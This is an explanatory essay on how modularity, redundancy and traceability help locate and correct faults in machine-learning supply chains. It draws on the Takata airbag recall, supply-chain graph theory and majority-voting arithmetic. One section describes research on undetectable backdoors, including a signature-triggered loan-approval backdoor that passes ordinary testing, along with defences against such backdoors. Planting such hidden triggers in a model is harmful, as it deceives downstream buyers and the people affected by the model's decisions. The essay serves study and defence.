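# Modular and redundant design for locating and correcting failures in machine-learning systems built from third-party components

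## How faulty parts are traced and replaced, and what changes with machine learning

In machine learning, a program called a model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written out by a programmer. Most organisations that sell such software build it partly from components that come from several suppliers, including datasets, trained models, software packages and online services. Components used to make or run a system are upstream of it, and systems built on those components are downstream. When a component has a defect, the companies downstream have to find and remove it. Engineers in older industries rely on two properties to do this. Modularity lets them test, remove or replace one part without changing the others. Redundancy means having more than one component that can do the same job, so that one can check or replace another.

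### The Takata airbag recall

The recall of airbag inflators made by Takata, a Japanese parts supplier, shows how this works for a physical product and how badly it can go. An inflator is a metal canister of solid propellant, which burns in a crash and fills the airbag with gas. In some of Takata's inflators the propellant burned too fast, the canister burst, and metal fragments flew into the cabin. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, counts at least 28 US deaths, according to Carrier Management (2026).

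Much of the public history of the search for the cause comes from Takata's *Report of TK Holdings Inc. Pursuant to Paragraph 33.a* (2016), which the company's lawyers submitted to NHTSA under a consent order. This is an interested party's account, but its dates and lot numbers are specific enough to follow. Takata concedes in it that some test reports it gave carmakers in 2000 omitted failures or contained altered results. For each inflator, Takata recorded when the propellant was loaded and which lot it came from. In May 2005 the company received photographs of an inflator that had burst in Alabama the year before, and its staff found the production data for that unit within about a day. Takata learned of three more ruptures in 2007, and all three inflators had been made within a little over two weeks in the autumn of 2000. The carmaker then collected 86 inflators of the same lots from cars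 on the road. Takata set off 19 of them, and two burst. In November 2008, after a fourth rupture, the carmaker recalled about 3,940 units.

So far the records had worked, but inflators outside the recalled range kept bursting. Takata had first suspected damp air during assembly. It now suspected one of the presses that formed the propellant into wafers, and a second recall in 2009 covered about 440,000 vehicles. In August 2011 an inflator burst in Florida even though its propellant, according to the records, came from a press that Takata believed to be sound. The inflator had two chambers, each with its own supply of propellant. The electronic system logged changes of lot for only one supply, and workers noted changes to the other on paper. Takata concluded that staff had also entered this particular change late. It could no longer be certain which inflators held the suspect propellant, so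 the carmaker recalled every inflator from the period when the suspect press was in use. Because of poor records, the carmaker had already notified the owners of more than 800,000 vehicles that spring in order to find 2,430 replacement inflators.

The press also turned out to explain only some of the failures. In 2013 an inflator burst that lay outside every earlier recall, and Takata and its outside experts eventually settled on a different probable cause: years of heat and humidity degrade this kind of propellant, and variation in manufacturing makes it worse. Lot numbers cannot identify which inflators have such a fault, and the recalls went nationwide. Takata's *Defect Information Report* (2015) for one inflator type shows that the fault had been hard to see because defective inflators nearly always worked. Takata estimated that about 202,000 of these inflators had deployed in US crashes,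 and it knew of eight ruptures. In its own tests, only 56 of 5,911 burst, even though the sample leaned towards humid regions.

Other delays were less excusable. Fortune (2016) reported that Takata learned of a rupture in Switzerland in 2003 and did not tell NHTSA. Claims Journal's *Gov’t Report Accuses NHTSA of Inadequate Recall Monitoring* (2018) describes an inspector general's audit, which found that NHTSA's "minimal action" in response to slow repairs may have held the recalls back between 2008 and 2015.

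Replacing a faulty inflator is simple in principle, since a dealer can swap it for a new one and leave the rest of the car as it was. Other airbag makers could help to supply the new ones. But a senator complained in the Congressional Record (2016) that carmakers were fitting replacements with the same hazard and that the recall might have to be redone. Carmakers also had to find the affected cars. Takata knew how many inflators it had sold to each carmaker, but only the carmakers could match them to vehicles, and they then needed the current owners' addresses. Krisher, in *Report Shows Takata Recall Still Moving Slowly*, put the share of faulty parts replaced by November 2017 at 43 percent. Three years later, the recalls covered about 67 million inflators, of which carmakers had repaired or otherwise accounted for about 50 million, according to Buretta (2020), in *Update on the State of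 the Takata Airbag Recalls*. Buretta, the independent monitor of the recalls, found that once a campaign had passed 60 percent completion, registration records were wrong for about half of the cars still unrepaired. In February 2026, FCA was still telling the owners of some 225,000 vehicles not to drive them, according to NHTSA's *Consumer Alert*.

### Four tasks

In engineering, a fault is a defect in a component, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that the fault causes. Dealing with faults and failures involves four tasks, and a system can be good at one and very bad at another.

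*Detecting* a failure means noticing that the system behaves wrongly, as when an inflator bursts and someone reports it. *Locating* its source means finding the faulty component, which took most of a decade in Takata's case. *Isolating* the fault means preventing further harm until a repair is ready, for instance by telling owners to leave the car parked. *Correcting* it means repairing or replacing the component. Modularity and redundancy help with each task in a different way.

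| Task | What modularity contributes | What redundancy contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Engineers can test each part by itself | Two parts doing the same job disagree, and the disagreement gives the alarm |
| Locating | Engineers can remove or swap one part at a time and see whether the failure goes away | A part believed to be sound is at hand for the swap |
| Isolating | Operators can cut off one part and leave the rest running | A standby takes over, so that the service continues |
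| Correcting | A repair leaves the other parts as they were, which limits what needs retesting | A replacement already exists, perhaps from another supplier |

The right-hand column holds only if the spare does not share the fault, and the senator's complaint was that the new inflators did. Neither modularity nor redundancy provides the records needed to trace a fault. An organisation also needs traceability, the ability to list everything a component was made from and everything made from it. Takata had to trace backward from a burst inflator to a batch of propellant, and forward from that batch to the cars.

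### What goes into a machine-learning product

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes a process by which many AI products are built. A developer first trains a model on a large dataset by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until the outputs fit the examples. The weights that result from this first, general training are called pretrained weights, and other organisations can reuse them. One of these organisations might then fine-tune the model by continuing the training on a smaller, specialised dataset, which changes the weights again. An app that transcribes and summarises visits to the doctor could combine one company's pretrained language model, a second company's fine-tuning, and patient data from two unrelated hospitals.

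A developer can adapt a model more cheaply by leaving the pretrained weights alone and training an adapter, a small set of additional weights that modifies what the model does. Another cheaper option is to build a retrieval index, a searchable store of documents from which the system fetches relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the user's question. Often the developer has no copy of the model. The provider runs it on its own machines, and the developer's software sends inputs and receives outputs through an interface.

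When tracing a fault, the important difference is how these components are joined. Some are *connected*, meaning they stay separate in the finished product and only pass outputs to one another. In a hiring tool, for example, one program might read the characters off a scanned application, another might extract the useful text, and a third might score the candidate. An engineer with access can inspect what passes from one part to the next, feed a part test inputs, or replace it.

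Training joins components differently. Fine-tuning adjusts weights that earlier training has already set, and afterwards there is generally no separate block of weights for each hospital's data. Components joined this way are *blended*. Hopkins and colleagues compare the usual mixing of AI components to a blended soup, and modular parts to Lego bricks, which keep their shape and colour when joined or pulled apart. Someone who has only the fine-tuned model cannot easily tell which components produced it.

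Most real products contain both kinds of join. A customer who reaches a model over an interface can treat it as a separate part, though the model's weights blend the contributions of many datasets. A document in a retrieval index remains separate, and an operator can delete it. An adapter falls in between. A developer can detach it, but it works inside the model's computation and fits only the pretrained weights it was trained with. Even a separate part may be outside the product maker's control. If the provider updates the model behind the interface, downstream products can break, and their makers may be unable to undo the change themselves.

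Machine learning also changes what it means to test a part. Takata's engineers could cut an inflator open and measure the propellant. At one stage of the investigation, they treated wafers denser than 1.68 grams per cubic centimetre as acceptable and those at around 1.65 or less as unacceptable. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that every component in a conventional design has a written functional specification, whereas a learned component is specified by a set of training examples. Nobody can collect an example for every possible input, so this specification always has gaps. Learned components also make mistakes at a significant rate even when nothing in particular has gone wrong with them, so a single bad output is weak evidence of a fault. Written specifications have gaps too, so the difference is one of degree. The carmakers'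 tests for Takata's inflators, for example, did not reproduce years of heat and humidity.

### The claim, and a hospital that illustrates it

Hopkins, Struckman, Klyman and Silbey (2025) conclude in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that AI supply chains "lack the modularity, redundancies, or conventional supply chain practices" that let people identify, isolate and easily correct failures.

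This combines a descriptive claim, that AI supply chains lack these properties, with a causal one, that the properties make failures tractable elsewhere, so an AI supply chain with more of them would be easier to repair. The paper argues for both claims but tests neither, because its subject is who in the chain has the power to obtain a remedy. It also argues that although AI supply chains grew up with little shared planning, people build them and so could design them to cope with such risks.

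The comparison with older industries calls for some caution, because replacing faulty parts can be difficult there too, as the Takata airbag recall showed. In one respect replacement is easier in AI, because a provider that serves a model over an interface can replace it for all its customers at once, without having to contact each one as a carmaker does. But a faulty update would reach them just as quickly.

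Hopkins and colleagues describe a hypothetical example. A hospital uses an electronic patient-record system from one company. A second company supplies a speech-to-text model that turns doctors' dictation into entries in the record. A third supplies a model that reads the record and estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Several hospitals are trying the sepsis model under short contracts that they renew if it performs well. One day the speech-to-text company releases an update that improves accuracy overall but is worse at recognizing a few medical terms when doctors with certain accents say them. This changes the records slightly, and in some hospitals the sepsis scores no longer reflect patients' real risk. Doctors respond less to dangerous cases, and a few hospitals drop the sepsis model even though its maker did nothing wrong.

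The three products in this chain pass text and scores between them but remain separate. The chain is therefore modular by the Lego test, but all four tasks are still hard.

The fault is hard to detect because it causes a silent failure, in which the system keeps running and returns plausible output without raising an error. The speech-to-text company sees that its average accuracy has improved, but it can't see patient outcomes. A sepsis model always misses some patients, so a few more misses in a few hospitals could be mistaken for bad luck until somebody compares outcomes by site.

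When the sepsis company does notice, it has to locate the cause, and it may not even know that the speech-to-text company exists. The symptom appears in its own product, so its engineers will naturally look there. The record company deals with everyone involved and is best placed to connect the two events, but it gains little by doing so and might expose itself to blame. A list of components with their versions and update dates (an AI bill of materials is one form of this) would at least help engineers identify the update as a possible cause. Redundancy could also help locate the fault, even when switching to another component doesn't fix the problem. Suppose that a hospital replaces the sepsis model with a competitor's and the scores stay bad. Its patients are no better off, since both models read the same corrupted notes, but the hospital has learned that the fault probably lies in what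 the two models share.

Separate parts help most with isolating a fault. The sepsis company can stop feeding dictated notes to its model, and the hospital can switch off either product. Both steps have drawbacks, because the notes carried useful information and doctors relied on the dictation. If one supplier bundles the products, the hospital may have to give up the whole bundle to remove one part. How often that happens depends on the structure of the market.

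The obvious correction is to roll back to the earlier version of the speech-to-text model, but that version was worse for most doctors, and the company that would have to restore it is not the one losing contracts. A rollback also leaves errors in the records that the faulty version has already written. Hopkins and colleagues warn that the biased transcripts may also end up in future training data. Once someone has trained the sepsis model on them, the fault spreads from a connected part into blended weights, and restoring the old speech-to-text model no longer removes it. The repairs still possible can therefore depend on how long a fault goes unnoticed.

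The case is invented, so it cannot show how often such things happen or whether a better-designed chain would have coped. Evidence on those points comes from several kinds of work. Mathematical arguments can establish what is impossible to recover from a model's weights or outputs under given assumptions, and when spare components stop being worthwhile. In controlled experiments, researchers plant a fault themselves so they can check whether a method finds or removes it, but the systems are usually smaller and tidier than commercial ones. Surveys of public model repositories count how many components have usable documentation, but don't cover what companies keep private. Incident reports describe real failures and their consequences, but only those that somebody noticed and was willing to publish. This is a serious bias because the failures of most interest are silent. Practitioners can describe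 what they do when a component goes wrong, as far as they remember and their employers allow.

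## Theory: why the parts of a trained model are hard to tell apart

In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins and colleagues also state the idea behind the soup and Lego comparison in mathematical terms. This statement makes it easier to see exactly what they claim and where the claim might fail.

### A supply chain as a graph

They represent a supply chain as a directed graph, a set of nodes connected by arrows (edges). Each node is a dataset or a model, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the second depends directly on the first. A node's parents are the nodes whose arrows lead straight into it, and its ancestors are all the nodes from which a path of arrows leads to it. For example, a fine-tuned model has two parents, the pretrained model and the fine-tuning dataset, and the pretraining dataset is a more distant ancestor. Every node with parents also has a mapping, the operation that produces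 it from them.

Developers usually know their own suppliers but not their suppliers' suppliers. If a developer knows the graph only up to *m* steps upstream, interactions among ancestors further away are what Hopkins and colleagues call *hidden interactions*. In the hospital example, the speech-to-text company is two steps upstream of the sepsis company, which may not know about it. Hidden interactions can cause problems even when nobody has changed anything. If a fine-tuning dataset shares a source with the pretrained model's data, the finished model may be overconfident on the shared material, and its developer has no reason to check for this.

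*Dispersed control* exists at a node when somebody could change the mappings of nearby ancestors so that no change to the node's own mapping would restore the old behaviour. If the new speech-to-text model always misspells a drug's name in the same way, the sepsis company can add a rule that corrects the spelling. But if the model writes "hypertension" whenever a doctor says either "hypertension" or "hypotension", no change to the company's own model can recover from that word whether the doctor meant high or low blood pressure.

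This definition is very broad because it covers any change a supplier could make. A supplier can always deliver something useless, so almost every product with outside suppliers qualifies, including a wooden table. It is more informative to ask whether a particular update destroys information that someone downstream needs.

### Inferring a history and replacing a part

Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a node is *non-modular* when two different sets of mappings for the node and its ancestors would give the node the same behaviour. For example, suppose a model has a single weight, which is 3 after fine-tuning. Pretraining could have set it to 2 and fine-tuning added 1, or pretraining could have set it to 1 and fine-tuning added 2. Someone who has only the finished model cannot tell which happened, so if the weight ought to be 2, they don't know whether to blame the pretraining or the fine-tuning.

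But many plainly modular products also meet this definition. Suppose two factories make identical table legs by different methods. Nobody can tell from a finished table which factory made its legs, but the owner can still unscrew a wobbly leg and fit another. Likewise, running a program that doubles a number and then one that triples it gives the same result as running them in the reverse order. An engineer who can read the number passed between the two programs will still quickly find out which one is broken.

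So the formula captures the impossibility of inferring a product's origins from its behaviour. That is a real obstacle to locating a fault, but records can overcome it. The factory can stamp its legs, and a developer can keep a model's lineage, the record of which datasets and models it came from and by what steps. (Researchers have also devised tests that try to infer a model's origin when the records are missing.)

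Blending is a different obstacle, and it appears when someone tries to replace a part. Suppose now that fine-tuning moves the weight halfway from its starting point to 4. If the pretrained weight is 2, fine-tuning adds 1, which gives 3. The developers then learn that the pretrained weight was faulty and should have been 1. Their records are perfect, so they replace the 2 with 1, keep the +1 from fine-tuning, and get 2. But fine-tuning from 1 would have added 1.5 and given 2.5. The fine-tuning's contribution depended on the faulty weight, so a correct replacement requires running the fine-tuning again.

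This is much closer to what engineers want from modularity. Hopkins and colleagues convey it with their Lego bricks, but their formula, which they offer only as one possible way to study the problem, expresses the difficulty of inferring origins rather than blending. The difference matters in practice because better records solve the problem of inferring origins but don't reduce blending.

### Explanations passed from one model to the next

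Components that stay separate can also be hard to diagnose if each company can examine only its own. Hopkins and colleagues study this problem using a chain of models inside a hiring tool. Each company receives an explanation of its supplier's model, combines it with an explanation of its own model, and passes the result on. Each explanation is a list of numbers measuring how much the output changes when each input changes slightly. LIME, a popular method, estimates these numbers by making many small changes to the inputs and fitting a linear formula to the outputs.

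Combining two explanations of this kind means multiplying them. Suppose an extra year of employment raises the first model's experience score by 2 points, and each of those points raises the second model's hiring score by 3. An extra year then adds 6 points to the hiring score. If both companies overestimate their own figure by 10 percent, they report 2.2 and 3.3, and the combined figure is 7.26, which is 21 percent too high. An engineer who wants to know why the tool rejected somebody would give too much weight to experience.

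The theorem generalises this to a chain of *d* models, each of which works on the output of the one before. It assumes that the models respond smoothly to small changes and that the nudges are vanishingly small. It also assumes that each company's explanation of its own model equals the true one plus random errors. These errors average zero, have variance σ² and are independent of everything upstream. In slightly simplified notation, the expected squared error of the final explanation is at most

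Kᵈ⁻¹ × (squared error of the first explanation) + bnσ² × (1 + K + K² + … + Kᵈ⁻²), where K = a + nσ².

Here *n* is the number of values each model outputs. *a* is an upper limit on the square of the factor by which any one model amplifies a small change, and *b* is an upper limit on the squared size of the true explanation that a company receives from upstream.

For example, suppose nσ² is 0.1, *b* is 1, and the first explanation has a squared error of 0.1. Then K is 1.1 if each model passes small changes on at full strength (*a* = 1), and 0.6 if each model damps them so that *a* is 0.5.

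| Models in the chain | Bound on squared error, K = 1.1 | Bound on squared error, K = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 1.59 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 5.73 | 0.25 |

When K is greater than one, each additional model enlarges the error it receives and adds some of its own, so the bound grows exponentially. When K is exactly one, the bound grows linearly, and when K is less than one, the received error shrinks at every step and the bound levels off. Whether errors grow exponentially with the length of the chain, as is often claimed, therefore depends on the models. Error can still be a problem when the bound levels off, because if every model damps its input, the true effect also shrinks along the chain, and even a small error may outweigh it.

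Hopkins and colleagues also construct a chain that reaches the upper bound, since the bound alone does not prove that errors ever get that large. Their construction is consistent only if *a* is 1, because the true explanation has to keep the same size at every stage. Any error then makes K greater than 1, so errors can grow exponentially. In the example with K = 1.1, the expected squared error after ten models is larger than the squared size of the true explanation.

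A company can avoid this problem by ignoring its suppliers' explanations and instead making small changes to the original input and observing the chain's final output. Hopkins and colleagues assume that companies will rarely do this, because each explanation can take hundreds or thousands of queries, which could raise costs by orders of magnitude. That assumption is reasonable for routine explanations of every hiring decision, but less convincing for an engineer investigating one serious failure, who may be glad to pay for the extra queries.

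They then simulated trees of models in which each small neural network received the original input and the outputs of several networks upstream. They ran 50 trials on artificial data with 12 features. For 100 inputs in each trial, they compared the explanation assembled from the parts with one computed with access to the whole tree. The two explanations differed more in direction as the trees got deeper or wider. The squared difference between them also rose at the median and for the worst-affected inputs, though it seemed to fall slightly for the least-affected tenth. Finally, they measured how far a rejected applicant would have to move, following each explanation, before the decision changed. The distance was consistently longer with the assembled explanation.

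Hopkins and colleagues used three-layer networks and didn't try to make them accurate, since only the explanations mattered. The explanation they used as the standard was itself a LIME estimate from 50 or 100 nudges. The simulation is good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on the theorem's simplifying assumptions, but poor evidence of how large the effect would be in a commercial hiring tool.

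### Entanglement

Engineers had run into related problems years earlier. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) draws on experience of running machine-learning systems at Google. It calls the central problem entanglement and sums it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". When a model combines many input signals, training sets each signal's weight in relation to all the others. If one signal is changed, added or removed and the model is retrained, the weights on the other signals may change too.

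One of their cases is a particular problem for upstream repair, because the repair itself causes the failure. Suppose a supplier's thermometer reads two degrees too high, and a model trained on its readings learns to subtract two degrees. The supplier then fixes the thermometer without telling anyone, and the model keeps subtracting two degrees from readings that are now correct. The thermometer and the model are separate parts, and each would pass a test by itself against its own specification, but training has fitted the model to the thermometer's original fault.

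Developers sometimes build such dependence on purpose. When a model nearly solves a new problem, they may train a second model to make small corrections to its output, and later a third to correct the second. Sculley and colleagues warn that this can end in an "improvement deadlock", where making any one model more accurate makes the whole system worse. Other dependences arise unintentionally. If one team logs a model's predictions and another starts using the log without the first team being told, the first team cannot know whom its next update will affect.

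Sculley and colleagues suggest that a team keep a frozen copy of an input signal and switch to the new version only after testing it, though the team then has to work with stale data and maintain several versions. They also suggest restricting access to a model's output, so that users have to declare themselves, and running an ensemble, a group of models whose answers the system combines. Ensembles often work because the models make different mistakes, so improving one model can make the combined answers worse if its remaining mistakes coincide more with those of the others. Sculley and colleagues give no figures for how often any of this happens, and "everything" seems an exaggeration, because a frozen copy holds a change back until someone has tested it.

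Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, apply similar reasoning to products built around large language models. In their example, an employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database supplies the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service, given this context, classifies the case as a crisis. A language model then responds as if to a crisis, and the employee's momentary stress leads to a formal report. Each component may have done roughly what its maker intended. Testing the components one at a time could miss the problem, while testing only the finished chatbot would show that something had gone wrong but not where.

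Neumann and Singh think that in some supply chains, components of an AI product remain separate enough to audit individually. Which ones do depends partly on the level at which someone looks. To an outside auditor, a content-moderation service is a single component. Its own engineers see a model, several filters, a queue for human review and settings for each customer. A customer can replace the whole service but not one filter inside it, whereas an engineer at the provider may be able to do both. Calling an AI system modular or non-modular therefore makes little sense without saying who wants to replace what. Neumann and Singh's paper is an argument about how to audit such systems, and they have not measured how often cascades like the chatbot's occur.

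### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Unlike the accidental faults discussed so far, a backdoor is planted deliberately. It is hidden behaviour that appears only on particular inputs, and the person who plants it can design it so that inspection does not find it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires another company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves the loan. When the bank tests the model on a sample of ordinary applications, it works well.

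One construction by Goldwasser and colleagues can add a backdoor to any model. It uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the altered model finds a valid signature in the fine details of an input, it gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, it answers normally. A tester who can only send inputs and read outputs would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. They also show that backdoors of this type can persist when the customer trains the model further.

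This result does not rule out detection by someone who can read the weights. But for two types of network with a single layer of units between input and output, they prove that even the complete weights and training data would not help. The attacker trains the network on honest data with the ordinary algorithm and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a related result for some networks with many layers.

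The 2022 guarantees apply only to efficient tests, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. They do not cover a search through every possibility. They also assume that no efficient method can solve certain mathematical problems. Much of cryptography rests on similar unproved assumptions.

The result also depends on how much the attacker controls. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. The model has to learn from those examples which inputs should trigger the hidden behaviour. A defender with an equally large set of labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule, so if a rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker cannot install it this way either. The proof doesn't guarantee that a defender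 will notice the backdoor or find enough examples of triggers to learn from. Still, it suggests that a buyer has more to fear from a malicious supplier of trained weights than from one who can only mislabel data.

These results limit what companies that buy models can learn from testing a part by itself. A test may expose a backdoor, but a model can pass every efficient test and still have one.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

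*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that removes backdoors whether or not anyone can detect them. The paper compares this to washing your hands without first checking them for germs. The method builds on an old technique for getting correct answers from an unreliable program.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers from 0 to 99, starting again at 0 after 99, and gives wrong answers for 15 percent of inputs, scattered at random. Someone who wants to know 37 + 48 can pick a random number, say 20, and have the program calculate 37 + 20 and 48 − 20. It returns 57 and 28, then adds those to get 85. Other random numbers give other routes to the same answer. Each route takes three calculations, so the chance that at least one is wrong is no more than 45 percent. Over many routes, the most common answer is almost certainly right, and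 the user doesn't need to know which sums the program gets wrong.

The same approach works for a learned model if the correct answers for different inputs are related in a known way. Suppose the correct answer is close to a linear function of the input. To get a trustworthy answer for one input, the defender picks two random points that lie on a straight line with it, runs the model on both, and uses the line through the two answers to estimate the answer for the original input. The defender repeats this many times and takes the median. This works even if an attacker has corrupted the model's answers for the original input and everything near it, because the model would have failed a simple accuracy test if most of the random points were corrupted.

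The defender only has to query the model, so a customer who uses it through an interface could apply the method too. The basic version magnifies the model's ordinary errors roughly in proportion to the number of input variables. Goldwasser and colleagues also give versions for polynomials and for certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees.

All of these versions require assumptions about the data, but not about the supplier's honesty. The correct answers must follow a suitable pattern, and in the main results the inputs must be spread evenly over their range. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any method of this kind, which can only query the model, takes at least as much work as training a new model for some sorts of data. If the correct answers follow no pattern, knowing some of them doesn't help predict the rest. Loan decisions and doctors' notes do not obviously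 have the regularity that the proofs require, and Goldwasser and colleagues present their work as preliminary evidence that such methods might one day protect real models.

Even so, the method lets the defender correct a component's answers without locating the fault or even knowing that there is one. In manufacturing, correcting a fault seems to depend on locating it first. Takata's engineers, for example, had to locate the bad propellant before carmakers knew which inflators to replace.

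Proofs like these can show that a test must sometimes fail, or that a repair can succeed, but they can't show how often real faults are like the ones they describe. For example, nobody designed the hospital's speech-to-text error to escape detection.

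## Theory: what redundancy can and cannot do

The method for removing backdoors asks one model many related questions, which is an unusual form of redundancy. More often, several components do the same job, and the benefit to the operator depends on how they are arranged.

### Voting, comparing and switching

*A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance* (Butler, 2008) describes several uses of redundancy in safety-critical computers. An operator can *mask* a fault by running several components at once and passing on the majority answer, so that the wrong answer never reaches the user. The operator can also *detect* a fault by comparing the answers and raising an alarm when they differ, or run one component and keep a spare to *switch* to. NASA describes an experimental computer of this last type at its Jet Propulsion Laboratory, whose spare processors and memories stayed unpowered until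 a working unit developed a permanent fault.

Switching helps only if somebody knows that the working component has failed. A failure is easy to notice when the component stops, but hard to notice when it is silent. A hospital could have a second speech-to-text product under contract and never use it, because nothing shows that the first is making mistakes. Masking, by contrast, protects users even when nobody notices the fault. But unless someone records the outvoted answers, the faulty component stays in place, and one more fault elsewhere may change the result of the vote.

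Two components can reveal a fault by disagreeing. If one program transcribes a word as "hypertension" and another as "hypotension", at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. If a third program agrees with one of them, an engineer can suspect the other. This reasoning is safe only if no more than one program is wrong. If two make the same mistake, the correct program is the one that disagrees, and an engineer who trusts the majority will replace it. If all three make the same mistake, comparing their outputs won't reveal it.

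The logic that compares answers and chooses between them can also be faulty. Butler reports that most problems found in flight tests of an experimental F-16 fighter came from defects in the software that managed its redundant parts.

### The arithmetic of a majority

The standard calculation comes from hardware. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, considered computers for space and military uses in which repair during operation was impractical. Suppose that each of three versions fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, and that the failures are independent, so one version's failure makes another's no more likely. All three fail with probability p³. Any particular pair fails while the third version works with probability p²(1 − p), and there are three such pairs. The majority's failure rate is therefore

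p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³.

If each version fails 5 percent of the time, this is 0.0075 − 0.00025 = 0.00725, or 0.725 percent, about a seventh of the rate for one version. If each fails half the time, voting fails as often as a single version, and above that rate it fails more often.

Lyons and Vanderkulk also showed that redundancy works better when it is applied to each module of a system rather than to the system as a whole. If a single computer has a 37 percent chance of completing its mission, the formula gives three complete copies with one vote at the end only a 31 percent chance. But if designers divide the computer into 60 equally reliable modules, build three of each and put a vote after every module, the chance rises to 95 percent, because two good copies of a module outvote a bad one before its error reaches the next stage. This calculation assumes that the voting circuits never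 fail. Real ones do, so beyond some point dividing the computer further makes it less reliable.

If a hiring tool is made of programs that pass text to one another, its operator can hold such votes at the points where text is passed. The internal numbers of two separately trained models generally don't correspond, so the operator of a blended model can compare only the final answers of whole models.

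Learned components are also harder to compare because even sound ones make mistakes. Two independent yes-or-no classifiers that are each wrong 5 percent of the time disagree on 9.5 percent of inputs. If a bad update raises one classifier's error rate to 6 percent, they disagree on 10.4 percent. Nobody could investigate every disagreement, but an engineer who tracked the disagreement rate over about ten thousand inputs would probably see it rise, without knowing any of the correct answers.

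### Inputs that are hard for every version

All these figures assume independent failures. That may be reasonable for parts that wear out at random, but a copied program contains the same mistakes as the original. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that every copy fails when an input triggers one of these mistakes. The computer scientist Brian Randell argued in 1975 that software needs "redundancy of design" instead of simple replication (quoted in De Florio, *Application-level Fault-Tolerance Protocols*, 2016). N-version programming is one way to provide this. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system takes a vote on their outputs.

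Keeping the teams apart does not make their programs fail independently, however. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagine the whole population of programs that programmers might write for a task. Let θ(x) be the fraction of them that fail on input *x*, which measures how hard that input is. If the developers pick two programs independently, both fail on *x* with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

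p² + Var(θ),

where *p* is the average failure rate and Var(θ) is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise the versions fail together more often than independent ones would, even if the teams never spoke. Seeing one version fail suggests that the input is a hard one, which makes it more likely that the other version has failed too.

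For example, suppose that each version fails 1 percent of the time on 90 percent of inputs and 41 percent of the time on the other 10 percent. Each still fails 5 percent of the time overall (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 41 = 5). But a majority of three fails on 0.03 percent of the easy inputs and 36.6 percent of the hard ones, or about 3.7 percent of all inputs. Voting therefore removes about a quarter of the failures, compared with the six-sevenths calculated for independent versions.

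Locating the faulty version also becomes less reliable. Suppose the answers are yes or no, and the vote splits two to one. With independent versions, the dissenting version is correct in 5 percent of such splits. In this example it is correct in 30 percent, so an engineer who always blamed the dissenting version would often investigate the wrong component.

In one case that Eckhardt and Lee calculated, a single version fails twice in 10,000 inputs. If failures were independent, five versions would bring the rate below one in a billion, but under their assumption about how difficulty varies across inputs, it takes seventeen. Adding versions can even do harm, because a larger vote is more likely to get an input wrong if more than half of all possible versions fail on it. But if no input makes more than half of them fail, a majority vote does at least as well on average as a single version.

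They had to assume these spreads of difficulty because there was so little data. Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment soon confirmed that separately written programs fail together, and Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, found the same for programs written by AI. The theory should also apply to trained models, because it doesn't depend on how the versions are produced. For example, a strong accent or a blurred scan may be hard for every model trained on similar data.

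### Deliberately different methods

If the versions struggle with the same inputs, one remedy is to develop them in different ways. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend the model by giving each development method its own pattern of difficulty. The chance that a version from method A and a version from method B both fail is then

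p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The final covariance term is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Using different methods can therefore reduce how often both fail on the same input, in theory to below the rate expected if their failures were independent.

The table shows how much this could matter if the failure rates stay at 1 and 41 percent but each of three methods finds a separate tenth of the inputs hard. Its last row again assumes yes-or-no answers.

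| | Independent failures | Same hard inputs | Separate hard inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version fails | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Two given versions both fail | 0.25% | 1.69% | 0.09% |
| Majority of three fails | 0.73% | 3.69% | 0.27% |
| Odd one out is correct when the vote splits | 5% | 30% | 2% |

The last column shows an ideal case. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application, and they think methods will usually share some of their difficulties. They also warn that mixing methods can make a vote among three worse. Suppose that each pair of methods A, B and C fails together on a different 5 percent of inputs, and no method fails on any other input. Each method then fails on 10 percent of inputs, but the majority is wrong on 15 percent, which is worse than any single method. The models also describe averages over many possible versions,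 and a particular trio may be much better or worse, so developers still have to measure how often their own versions fail together.

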